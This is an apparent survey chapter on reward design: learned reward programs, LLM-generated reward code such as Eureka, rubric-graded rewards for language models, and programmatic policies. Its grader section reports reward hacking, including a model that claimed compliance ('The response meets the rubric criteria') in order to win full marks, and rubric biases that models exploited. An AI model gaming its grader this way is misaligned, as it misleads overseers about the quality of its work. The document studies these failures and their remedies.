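    ?2 + ?3 <= 0      picking up and dropping earns nothing overall
    ?4 <= 0           water never earns a reward
```

The constraint on ?2 + ?3 stops the robot from accumulating reward by repeatedly picking up and dropping the parcel. But the constraints do not determine the exact reward values. For example, a reward of 10 for delivery, 0 for picking up or dropping the parcel, and a penalty of 2 for water satisfy all three constraints, yet the robot still takes the shorter route through the puddle.

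The program can use the whole run to compute rewards. In a puzzle where the agent needs a key to open a door, Zhou and Li's sketch counts how often the agent has closed the door, and stops penalising it once the total penalty would outweigh the reward for unlocking. A program can keep an unlimited count, which a reward machine cannot, and can imitate any reward machine by storing the machine's state in a variable. As with reward machines, someone has to supply the code that recognises each event.

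### Inferring the amounts from an expert

Training a new agent for every possible set of amounts, and comparing each one with the expert, would take far too long. Zhou and Li instead adapt an idea from generative adversarial networks, where one network produces imitations while another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from the real thing. Three components learn together:

- The **sampler** proposes values for the blanks. It is a bell-shaped distribution with a mean and a spread for each blank.
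- The **policy** learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, using the program with the sampler's mean values filled in.
- The **discriminator** is a neural network that gives each step a score f and learns to tell the expert's runs from the runs that a candidate program favours.

A completed program l favours runs with a high total reward l(τ). Zhou and Li make this precise by giving each run τ a probability proportional to p(τ) · exp(l(τ)), where p(τ) reflects how the environment behaves. The discriminator's estimate that a single step came from the expert is

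exp(f) / (exp(f) + exp(r)),

where r is the reward that the program gives for that step. Training adjusts f to make the classifications correct and adjusts the sampler to make them wrong. Ideally, this ends when the program favours exactly the runs that the expert produces, so that the discriminator can do no better than guess.

The method does not need a new policy for each candidate. It reuses the current policy's runs and gives each a weight of exp(l(τ)) divided by the probability of the policy's choices in that run. Suppose the policy is equally likely to produce two runs. In one, the robot picks up the parcel and delivers it. In the other, it picks the parcel up and drops it five times. Consider two candidate programs:

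- With 2 for delivery, 1 for picking up and 0 for dropping, the totals are 3 and 5. The weights are e³ ≈ 20 and e⁵ ≈ 148, so the useless run gets 88% of the weight.
- With −1 for dropping, the totals are 3 and 0, and the delivery gets 95% of the weight.

The expert's recordings contain only deliveries. The discriminator can easily distinguish them from the runs that the program without a penalty gives high reward to, so the sampler moves towards the program with a penalty.

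The output of a program with "if" statements may not change smoothly as the values in its blanks change, so the method cannot simply use gradients to find better values. In each round, it draws 16 sets of values, scores them on the same runs, and makes the sampler more likely to produce the sets that scored well.

In theory, the constraints rule out every program that breaks them, but a bell-shaped distribution always gives some probability to forbidden values. In practice, Zhou and Li therefore apply a heavy penalty only when the sampler's mean values break a constraint. The constraints matter most for questions on which the recordings contain little evidence, such as how bad it is to drop a key when the expert never dropped one.

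### Results in three grid worlds

The tests used three families of puzzles with keys and doors. The agent saw at most a 7 × 7 area in front of it, and the built-in reward came only at the end of the task. The main comparisons were with GAIL and GAN-GCL, which use neural networks, without a sketch, to learn from recordings of an expert.

In DoorKey, on an 8 × 8 grid, both methods finished with returns close to 0 out of 1, even with ten recordings. Zhou and Li's agents learned the task with less practice than the same algorithms needed under the built-in reward. A single recording was enough for them to reach an average return of at least 0.8, with no extra practice. One recording was also enough in KeyCorridor, where the key may be in any of several rooms, and both rival methods failed there. In ObstructedMaze, where keys are hidden in boxes and balls block the doors, six recordings worked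 about as well as ten, but performance fell sharply with fewer than six.

The finished programs also worked in larger versions of the puzzles. Reward amounts learned on a 6 × 6 KeyCorridor grid were used to train new agents on 10 × 10 and 16 × 16 grids, and amounts learned in a two-room maze worked in a nine-room maze.

The sketches, however, contained a good deal of expert knowledge, while the rival methods had only the recordings. The sketch for ObstructedMaze has some 40 lines and about a dozen blanks. When the agent unlocks a door, the program looks back over the run, identifies the earlier actions that made this possible, and rewards them.

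Further tests examined what the sketch, the constraints and the recordings each contributed. When the reward amounts were chosen at random within the constraints, agents on a larger KeyCorridor grid learned more slowly than with the built-in reward, so a sensible structure with the wrong amounts can slow learning. With recordings but no constraints, the method solved DoorKey about as fast as an agent with the built-in reward, but more slowly than with constraints.

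### From building blocks to free-form code

Language models can write the structure of the program as well as set the amounts. In Language to Rewards, a system from 2023, one model fills in a template describing how the robot should move, and another turns the description into calls to prewritten reward functions. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) explains that a controller then plans movements under this reward in real time, so the user sees the result at once. Engineers have to prepare the template and the reward functions for each robot. Text2Reward removed this requirement. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Text2Reward generates complete reward code from a task description and a compact representation of the environment.

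Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave the model the environment's own source code and added a search. One run of Eureka works as follows:

1. The prompt contains a task description, the part of the source code that defines what the agent observes, and general advice on writing rewards. It leaves out any existing reward code.
2. The model, GPT-4 in the main experiments, writes 16 reward functions. Each returns a total and a list of its components, such as a reward for closeness and a penalty for speed.
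3. Each function that runs without an error trains a policy from scratch in a fast simulator.
4. A separate task score, F, rates each policy, and Eureka keeps the reward function whose policy scored highest.
5. The system writes a summary of how F and each component changed during training.
6. The next prompt contains the best function, this summary and advice on reading it. If a component hardly changed, for example, the model should rescale, rewrite or drop it.

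Eureka repeats this for five rounds. Ma and colleagues ran the whole search five times per task, which allows up to 400 reward functions.

In one example of these revisions, a robot hand must turn an object to a target orientation. The first version adds the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip to the reward, which encourages the hand to keep away. A revision replaces this with a term that grows as the fingertip gets closer. It also adds a component called "angular_velocity_penalty", which applies when the object turns faster than 0.5 units. The penalty is exp(−5 × (speed − 0.5)) with a weight of 0.2, so it subtracts 0.12 from the reward at a speed of 0.6 but only about 0.001 at a speed of 1.5. It therefore nearly vanishes at the high speeds that, judging by its name, it was meant to discourage. The code still runs, and a search guided by F can keep it as long as the hand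 turns the object.

### Eureka's results and the score behind them

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. They reported that its rewards outperformed expert-written ones on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% appears to include ties, because Eureka matched or beat the experts on all nine tasks in one group and 15 of 20 in the other, or 24 of 29 in total.

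The normalised score is 0 if a reward matches training directly on F, and 1 if it matches the expert's reward. Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging. This keeps a few very high scores from dominating the average, but it also counts any reward that does worse than training on F as 0.

The training settings had been tuned for the experts' rewards, which favoured the experts in the comparison. Eureka had the advantage of checking hundreds of candidates against F, the same measure used in the final comparison. The feedback helped. Without the summaries of the components, the average score on the nine-task group fell by 28.6%, and two rounds of 16 candidates did better than a single round of 32. Each task used five runs, and each run took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 processors.

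A person still has to write F. For a humanoid robot told to run as fast as possible, F measures only forward progress, so an ugly or unsafe gait can score well. In some door tasks, the English description and F seem to contradict each other. The described task in "DoorCloseInward" is to open a closed door, but its score requires a small distance between the handles, which suggests a closed door. When the two conflict, the search selects for F, not for the described task.

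Ma and colleagues also tried replacing the automatic summary with a person's comments. In each round, the model wrote one reward for the running humanoid, and a person described in everyday words what looked wrong. Twenty students from outside the project compared videos of the result and the original Eureka runner. A large majority preferred the version trained with comments, although it ran more slowly.

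### Coding errors and wrong rewards

A generated reward function can fail because its code is faulty or because correct code rewards the wrong behaviour. Software catches many coding errors. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which searches for rewards to train a language model, blocks unapproved imports, runs each function in two restricted settings and checks that it returns a list of numbers of the right length. These checks don't test whether the function rewards the right behaviour.

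Wang and colleagues examined both kinds of failure in grid worlds that included DoorKey and KeyCorridor. Given a brief description of the environment, Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes wrote reward functions that used the wrong number for an action or read data fields that the documentation did not mention. Other functions ran correctly but gave small rewards too often. One gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles, reaching the goal in only about 5% of runs.

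Giving the model a full description of the actions and data fields and a list of common mistakes eliminated the detectable coding errors. Every reward function that Wang and colleagues then evaluated passed their checks, but many of the agents trained with these functions still performed poorly. The table gives average success rates over ten runs, before and after the model revised its reward using feedback from short training trials.

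| Model | DoorKey, first attempt | DoorKey, revised | KeyCorridor, first attempt | KeyCorridor, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% | 94.6% | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.1% | 99.9% | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5% | 99.6% | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six changes is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The list of common mistakes may matter more than the specific diagnosis. In a separate KeyCorridor test with Haiku, revision based on training figures alone gave a success rate of 11.5%. Adding the list of common mistakes raised the rate to 70.7%, and adding specific warnings raised it further to 86.7%, though the second increase could be due to chance.

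The warnings can be wrong. One rule flagged any function that produced high reward but little success. Two simulated running tasks had no definition of success, so the recorded success rate was always zero and the rule issued a warning in every round. In response, the language model removed working parts of the reward.

Other systems show the same gap between valid code and a useful reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes one round of Eureka on a task where a robot arm presses a button. All eight reward functions passed verification, but the success rates of the policies they trained ranged from 0% to 89%. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes a generated reward that was meant to teach a robot to fold a chair but encouraged unfolding it. In another case, a reward search produced pushing when the task required picking up.

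### Watching the behaviour

Some mistakes that are obvious on video don't show up in the reward score. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a four-legged robot told to trot. It can drag its hind legs, pull itself along with its front legs, and still earn a high reward for moving forward. ROOT uses a video model to describe how each trained policy's behavior differs from the request. It stores every attempt in a tree, so the search can return to an earlier reward when a revision makes things worse.

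The team compared ROOT with Eureka, Text2Reward, Language to Rewards, CARD and LAPP. CARD refines reward code using feedback from training, and LAPP learns a reward from a language model's preferences between runs. Every method used Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The table gives accuracy on five gaits in simulation, measured from the robot's movements rather than from the generated reward.

| Gait | Eureka | Text2Reward | Language to Rewards | CARD | LAPP | ROOT |
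|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trot | 79.6% | 78.1% | 9.8% | 79.5% | 0.0% | 86.8% |
| Pace | 74.9% | 77.5% | 13.7% | 76.1% | 7.5% | 78.4% |
| Canter | 0.8% | 67.8% | 1.4% | 19.1% | 70.8% | 70.5% |
| Crab crawl | 1.8% | 65.2% | 32.3% | 1.4% | 31.2% | 47.7% |
| Spider creep | 1.0% | 15.9% | 35.0% | 12.6% | 54.4% | 35.5% |

ROOT is the most consistent, but it comes first on only two of the five gaits. Human judges preferred its behaviour in 51% to 63% of paired comparisons, and the low end is barely above chance. Eureka almost matches ROOT on the more familiar trot and pace but fails on the other three gaits. Newer language models alone are therefore unlikely to solve the problem if the search cannot identify the movement the user wanted.

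### From the simulator to real robots

A reward that works in simulation can also encourage behaviour that a real robot cannot perform. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) explain in *DrEureka* that straining the motors or moving unnaturally can often improve a simulated score, so the search tends to favour reward functions without safety terms. DrEureka therefore adds a prompt instruction asking for safe, smooth and stable movement. It then has the language model choose how much to vary friction, mass and other physical properties during training, so that the policy does not rely on one exact simulation.

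The team tested this on a Go1, a small four-legged robot, with a target speed of 2 metres per second:

| Training set-up | Average speed on the real robot (m/s) |
|---|---|
| Original Eureka | 0.00 |
| Human-designed reward and variation | 1.32 |
| DrEureka's reward, no variation | 1.21 |
| DrEureka, average of 16 set-ups | 1.66 |
| DrEureka, best of 16 set-ups | 1.83 |

The original Eureka policy also had no variation in training, so most of the gain seems to come from asking for safety in the reward. The comparison with the human design is looser, because that policy learned a range of speeds, not just this one. The team also chose the best DrEureka set-up after testing all 16 on the robot, and had no way to predict which would work. Before asking the language model for a set-up, DrEureka tests in simulation how far each physical property can change before the first policy fails. Without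 those results, 15 of the 16 policies moved so jerkily that the team counted their speed as zero.

DrEureka also trained the robot to balance on a yoga ball, a task that had no human-designed reward. The robot stayed on for an average of 15 seconds in the laboratory.

Researchers can also test a reward on real movements without training a policy. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) generates rewards without trial and error, then applies them to recordings of a person steering a real robot through three tasks. The rewards distinguished successful attempts from failed ones with an average score of about 96.5%, where guessing would score 50%. This is good evidence that they recognise ordinary success and failure, but weaker evidence that they have no loopholes, because people trying to do a task don't look for the loopholes that a learning algorithm often finds.

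### Cheaper searches

Eureka trains up to 80 policies per run, and some later systems work on the same scale. *R²E* (2026) also generates 16 candidates in each of five rounds and adds error logs to the next prompt. Wang and colleagues use one to four language model calls and train on ordinary processors, but their grid worlds are much simpler than Eureka's robot hands. With the same four calls and the same amount of training, a small Eureka-like search did at least as well as their diagnostic method. It scored 98.4% against 94.6% on DoorKey and 61.7% against 46.5% on KeyCorridor, though neither difference was statistically clear.

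The benefit of the more elaborate searches is uncertain. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six methods under matched conditions and tested 30 design choices. Many had small or inconclusive effects on new tasks, and only a few simple ones clearly helped. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) finds that independent attempts can often match an evolutionary search while using far less text from the language model. That work is not specific to reward design, where training policies may take more compute than generating code. In Eureka's own test, revision did better than fresh attempts, but the test compared equal numbers of candidates, not equal amounts of text.

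### What people supply and what they can miss

Zhou and Li's method requires an engineer to supply event detectors, a sketch, constraints and recordings of an expert. With Eureka, the user supplies a task description, a simulator and a score for the finished behaviour. This is much less work if the simulator and the score already exist, but the different inputs allow different mistakes.

If the person setting up the parcel task forgets about the puddle, the sketch in Zhou and Li's method has no line for wet tiles and gives the same reward for a wet step as for a dry one. Recordings of an expert walking around the water cannot fix this, because they are only used to fill in blanks already in the sketch. The program is short, so someone reading it has a fair chance of noticing the omission.

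Eureka might recover from the same oversight, since the source code includes a variable for wet tiles and the language model may add a penalty on its own. But if the score counts only deliveries within a time limit, a reward without the penalty can score as well or better, and the search may drop the penalty. The user then receives a high score and a program they didn't write. To find the problem, they have to read the code closely enough to notice a misleading component like the angular-velocity penalty, or watch a run in which the robot encounters water.

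Even a correct sketch can be filled in with a wrong amount. If the expert made every recording on a dry day, little determines ?4 except the constraint that it must not be positive, which zero satisfies. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of cases in which agents exploited their objectives, recommends distrusting a new objective even after extensive testing. A useful test of the parcel robot would have to include a puddle, which a tester is unlikely to include without having already thought of it.

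## Written rules as the reward for language models

It is hard to write code that checks whether a refusal is polite or medical advice is cautious. Language model developers therefore write such requirements in ordinary sentences. A second language model, the grader, judges each response against them, and its judgments are used as the reward.

### One response, one score

In this kind of training, the language model is the policy, the prompt is the state and the whole response is the action. The episode ends after this one action, so discounting has no effect. The reward is a single score for the whole response and does not indicate which sentences contributed to it.

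Most of the recent experiments use GRPO, which scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. If all the responses to a prompt get the same score, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

For some tasks, a program can compute the score by comparing the final answer to a maths problem with the known answer, or by running the model's code against a set of tests. Researchers call these scores verifiable rewards. A confident tone does not affect them, but the program checks only what someone coded. A function that returns memorised outputs for the tested inputs passes every test, and a correct number gets full marks however poor the reasoning behind it. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), describes work in which combining program checks for closed problems with written criteria for open questions gave better results than using either alone.

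### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

Constitutional AI (2022) had a model compare responses using general principles, such as choosing the less harmful one. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, wanted closer control over when and how a chatbot refuses. Human labels had worked poorly for this. For example, some annotators favoured responses that gave a US suicide hotline number, which does not help users in other countries.

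The OpenAI team sorted requests into those the model should refuse briefly, those it should decline with empathy and those it should answer. The team then broke the rules for each type into propositions, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgemental language". The grader takes the prompt, the response and a proposition as input, and the method records the probability the grader assigns to "yes". The grader thus acts as a labelling function, but it labels text and outputs probabilities.

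The total reward is

R = R_learned + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … ,

where R_learned comes from a model trained on human judgements of helpfulness, and each φ is one of the grader's probabilities or a combination of them. As in Zhou and Li's sketches, people write the structure and an algorithm fills in the amounts. Here the evidence is a set of generated responses of known quality, four per prompt. For each pair in which response a should rank above response b, the loss is

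max(0, 1 + R(b) − R(a)),

which is zero once the better response leads by at least 1. With so few weights, the fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

The following example uses three propositions, and all its numbers are invented. The user has asked for something the model should refuse.

| Response | Apology | Refusal | Judgemental | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, polite refusal | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
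| Refusal with a lecture | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.6 |
| Harmful instructions | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.5 |

The weights start at 0.5 for an apology, 2 for a refusal and −1.5 for judgemental language. The polite refusal gets 0.49 + 1.90 − 0.075 from the rules and 0.2 from the learned reward, for a total of about 2.5. The lecture totals 1.2 and the harmful instructions 1.5, so the harmful instructions wrongly rank above the lecture. Raising the refusal weight to 4 changes the totals to 4.4 for the polite refusal, 3.1 for the lecture and 1.6 for the harmful instructions. Each response now scores more than 1 above the next, so the loss is zero.

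Researchers labelled 518 responses by hand and used them to refine the grader's instructions. The grader's accuracy depended heavily on its size. The largest grader judged 94% of propositions correctly and the smallest 44%.

#### What the F1 score combines

The team compared three large models, with people judging the responses. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the other two columns.

| Training | No disallowed content | No needless refusal | F1 |
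|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Added human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The model trained with the rules had a higher F1 score than the human-feedback baseline, 97.1 to 91.7, because the baseline refused too many harmless requests. The baseline did better on unsafe content alone. The model with no safety training also had a higher F1 score than the baseline, and its score was within 1.3 points of the rule-trained model's, which is not a clear difference given the margins of error. F1 treats a needless refusal as no less serious than a harmful answer, and a developer who disagrees could reasonably prefer the baseline.

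An earlier version of the baseline had refused every safe request in the evaluation. The annotators had followed their instructions, but only a third of their examples for safe requests included a refusal as a bad response. The rules avoid this problem by penalising every needless refusal during training. However, Mu and colleagues expected the method to be harder to apply to subjective tasks such as writing a good essay.

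### A checklist for each question

Polite refusals are much alike, but good answers to medical questions vary with the question. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave every question its own checklist, or rubric, in *Rubrics as Rewards*. A language model wrote 7 to 20 items per question, usually from a reference answer, and marked each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.

One way to combine the verdicts is a weighted average:

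score = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ,

where cⱼ is 1 if the response satisfies item j and 0 otherwise. The weights were 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. The alternative is to show the grader the whole checklist and ask for one grade from 1 to 10.

One of their examples is a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient in the first four hours. The standard formula yields 780 units, but the reference answer recommends about 150, because correcting the problem too fast is dangerous. The rubric has two essential items, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, and the weights add up to 5.3. A response that applies the formula correctly and recommends all 780 units at once fails the items on safe dosing, partial correction and the risk of overcorrection. It can still earn 2.7 of the 5.3 points, or 0.51, if the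 grader gives credit for the calculation even though that item also requires the safety adjustment. A strict grader would give 0.38. Under a weighted average, minor merits can offset a dangerous answer's main fault, which a hard constraint would prevent.

### How much the checklists add

On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the best version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training on a single overall grade. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the gain was 7%. A separate test on 1,000 HealthBench conversations helps explain the larger gain.

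| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| One overall grade | 23.9% |
| One overall grade, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Generated checklist, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Generated checklist, with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written checklist | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone closes most of the gap between the first row and the best one, and the checklist adds about four points. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the grader both in training and in the main HealthBench evaluation, so some of the gain may be specific to that grader. The multiple-choice gain does not have this weakness, but it is much smaller.

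The exact weights mattered little. In another test, removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2%. The team suspects that generated pitfalls are often too vague to catch the mistakes a model actually makes.

### Learning to satisfy the grader

A model that trains against a grader for long enough can learn to score well without meeting the criteria. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a task to derive a formula in statistical physics. One model described a derivation without supplying it, stated that its answer was at least 7,000 words long, and added, "The response meets the rubric criteria." The grader gave it full marks, while a competing response that included equations got 0.648.

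By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the first model's responses for language of this kind. When the researchers had the same grader mark those responses again, with an instruction to give no credit for mere claims, the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. For their final comparison, they required a different grader to quote supporting text and checked that the quotations appeared in the response.

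Before reinforcement learning, the first of the two models was trained to copy finished answers from a teacher model that could see the rubric. The second wrote its own answers while such a teacher indicated, word by word, what should come next. The search flagged only 1.7% of the second model's responses, and regrading barely changed its score.

Real graders have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a model has exploited. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted one bias at a time by adding a bonus of 0.5 for a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. The model exploited the bonus in six of eight settings. It sooner found features that already tended to appear in good answers, with discovery at step 68 in one case and step 478 in another. On HealthBench,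 training without a bonus raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

#### Stronger graders

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured reward hacking without deliberately introducing it. Every 25 training steps, they calculated the share of criteria newly credited by the training grader that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise.

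Both graders made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They marked a criterion as met when the response satisfied only part of it, credited claims that the response only implied, or accepted statements that were on topic but did not make the required point. A better grader therefore reduces the problem but does not eliminate it, and costs more to run on every response.

#### Hiding criteria and stopping early

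Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried a less demanding fix. At each step, they ignored a random 30% to 50% of the criteria, so that no single trick would raise the score every time. They scored all responses to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria to keep the comparison fair. They tracked quality with a stronger model that took no part in training. On ResearchQA, a set of research questions, the average score late in training was 57.4 with dropout and 50.4 without it. On the hard part of HealthBench, the gain was 2 points.

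Dropout mainly slowed the decline. The ResearchQA score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. The run without dropout had peaked at 67.5, so stopping it at the right moment would have helped more than dropout did. That moment is hard to recognise without using the stronger grader, because the training grader's score keeps rising.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside grader. They show the model the rubric, collect its responses, and measure how much less likely the model is to write them without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns the criteria. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked.

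### What the checklist leaves out

Even a grader that applies every criterion correctly can reward a worse answer. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the medical model trained with their stronger grader with the original model. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

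The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while only 8.6% concerned errors or unwanted content. A long answer that mentions everything scores well under such a rubric. The evidence is correlational, and the judges without a rubric were also language models, but the pattern matches the parcel robot example, in which the reward sketch omitted wet tiles.

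One remedy is to add criteria as new faults appear. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to compare the current model's responses with those of an earlier version or the starting model. The language model wrote new criteria for differences that the checklist did not cover, about eight per prompt. They also proved that, if the grader is accurate, the error that omitted criteria cause in a training update is at most proportional to their total weight. The table shows how often judges preferred each model's answers on two benchmarks. For these results, the new criteria came from comparisons with the previous step's model.

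| Training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% |
| One overall grade | 42.2% | 26.9% | 51.0% |
| Human-written checklist | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
| Checklist plus new criteria | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

The new criteria helped on every measure, but much of the apparent improvement seems to come from longer answers. After AlpacaEval's length adjustment, the fixed checklist shows no gain over the starting model, and the rise from 46.4% to 55.0% shrinks to 2.4 points.

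Checklists also become less useful as training progresses. Once every response to a prompt satisfies an item, that item no longer separates good responses from bad ones, and GRPO learns nothing from it. *RARE* (2026) found that this happened to more and more of the original items during training on video scripts. At three points, the researchers split training into two branches, one using the original shared rubric and the other a revised one. The revised rubric led to better scripts over the next 20 steps. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) automates the timing of revisions by switching to training the rubric writer when rewards stop distinguishing between responses.

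Rewriting the rubric during training changes the specification, and often no person reads the new version. *EvoRubric* (2026) limits this risk by keeping the original criteria and the grader fixed while the system learns additional criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs rubrics before training, when someone can still review them.

### When graders disagree

Capable graders often interpret the same criterion differently. In *Autorubric* (2026), two models disagreed on 600 of 2,793 verdicts, and Gemini 3 Flash was the more lenient in 75% of those cases. Leniency that raises the scores of all responses to a prompt equally does no harm under GRPO, which uses only the differences between those scores, but the model being trained can exploit leniency towards particular kinds of response.

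How closely a model's grades match people's also depends on the type of criterion. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five models with three people. On a rubric with checkable answers, agreement between models and people was 88% as high as agreement among the people. On two subjective rubrics, it was 58% and 66% as high. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), removing partial credit by switching from three possible marks to yes or no raised agreement with people by about 20 percentage points.

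Developers can drop the contested criteria or rewrite them. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) dropped them, which raised agreement with human labels from 0.604 to 0.743 on one benchmark, but the remaining criteria covered less of each answer. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had a model rewrite the clauses on which five graders disagreed most. On a set of news summaries, this raised agreement among the graders by 0.069, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but did not detectably change their agreement with expert ratings. On HealthBench, neither kind of agreement improved. Graders can converge on a reading that the experts do not share, so a developer still needs some human labels to check whether the grader applies the rule as its author meant it.

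## Policies learned as readable programs

The second way to give an agent a specification is to write part of it into the policy, as a program that a learning algorithm completes. Software can sometimes prove facts about such a program that no amount of testing could establish.

### Programs with open choices

Andre and Russell (2002) took this approach in *State Abstraction for Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Their language, ALisp, is the programming language Lisp with an extra kind of statement that marks a choice for the agent to learn. In plain words, the parcel errand could look like this:

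```
deliver the parcel:
    go to A
    pick up the parcel
    go to B
    put down the parcel

go to (place):
    repeat until the robot is at (place):
        choose north, south, east or west      <- learned
        take one step in that direction
```

The designer has fixed the order of the errand and left only the route open. The agent learns the best direction for each combination of environment state and position in the program, whereas a blank in a sketch gets one fixed answer. In the three-cell corridor, "at M, going to A" and "at M, going to B" are different situations, so the designer does not need a reward to put A first. The program has no rule about water, so the designer still has to penalise wet tiles or restrict the choice to directions that lead to a dry tile.

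The program also makes learning easier. *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition* (Marthi, Russell and Andre, 2012) splits the expected reward of a choice into three parts: the reward for the step, for the rest of the current subroutine, and for everything afterwards. "Go to A" always ends at A, so the third part is the same for every direction and the robot can ignore it when choosing where to move. If the robot had a battery, the route would affect the remaining charge, and the third part would matter.

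The third part also matters when the agent chooses between two depots. ALisp searches for the best policy the program allows, so its agent can pass up the nearer depot for one on the way to B, unlike an agent trained with HRM, the hierarchical method for reward machines. In a taxi simulation by Marthi and colleagues, an agent that ignored the third part was too willing to take generous passengers to remote places.

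An agent can follow its program and still behave in ways the program's author did not intend. In *Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, which describes a forerunner of ALisp, Andre and Russell wrote a program for a robot that delivered mail and patrolled four locations between deliveries. The program reduced the number of values to learn from 307,200 to 15,800. But the penalty for late mail was so large that the robot earned more reward by waiting in the mail room than by patrolling, and it learned to use the navigation subroutine to stay there. When Andre and Russell changed the program to prevent this, the robot patrolled as intended but earned less reward.

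In ALisp, a person writes the readable part of the program, and the learned choices are stored as numbers. In the keynote talk *Life*, Russell (2012) listed the question of where such programs come from as a next step for research. One answer is to learn the program as well as the choices.

### A sketch for a racing car

In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) learned a policy in the form of a readable program that controls the acceleration and steering of a simulated racing car with 29 sensors.

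Their sketch is built from proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controllers, which engineers have long used to keep a quantity near a target. A PID controller adds three terms, which are proportional to the current error, the sum of recent errors, and how fast the reading is changing. The earlier method for adjusting penalty weights used the same three terms. Each program in the sketch is either one PID controller or an "if … then … else" that chooses between smaller programs. The search has to find the conditions, the sensors and all the constants.

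This is the acceleration program it found for a track called Aalborg, slightly rearranged:

```
if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line:  target = 0.44
else:                                           target = 0.40

acceleration =  3.97 × (target − engine speed)
             +  0.01 × (sum of the last five values of target − engine speed)
             + 48.79 × (previous engine speed − engine speed)
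```

The program uses only two of the 29 sensors, track position and engine speed. A separate steering program is a single PID controller whose target is the centre line.

Suppose the car is off the centre line with its engine speed steady at 0.35. The first term is 3.97 × 0.05, or about 0.20, and the others add almost nothing, so the car accelerates. If the engine speed has just risen from 0.34 to 0.35, the last term is −0.49 and the total falls to about −0.29. The program therefore eases off when the engine speeds up quickly, even if the engine speed is still below the target. A reader can work this out from the code, but not why 48.79 is a good constant.

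### Searching by imitation

The search algorithm is called neurally directed program search (NDPS). It works as follows:

1. Train a neural network to drive, using the DDPG algorithm.
2. Drive a lap with the network and record what it does in each situation.
3. Generate a pool of programs that imitate these actions, run them all, and start from the one with the highest reward.
4. Drive a lap with the current program. Record what the network would have done in each situation the program reached, and add this to the data.
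5. List templates, which are programs similar to the current one but with the constants left blank. Shorter templates come first.
6. Fit the constants of each template so that its actions are as close as possible to the network's, and keep the best program.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 until the reward stops improving.

Step 4 is needed because the program makes mistakes that the network does not. When the program drifts towards a wall, it reaches situations that never occurred on the network's laps, and it needs correcting most in those situations.

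Step 6 uses Bayesian optimisation, which estimates how good other values are likely to be, based on the constants tried so far, and then tries a promising set. This suits problems where each trial takes a lot of time or computation and the effect of a small change is hard to calculate.

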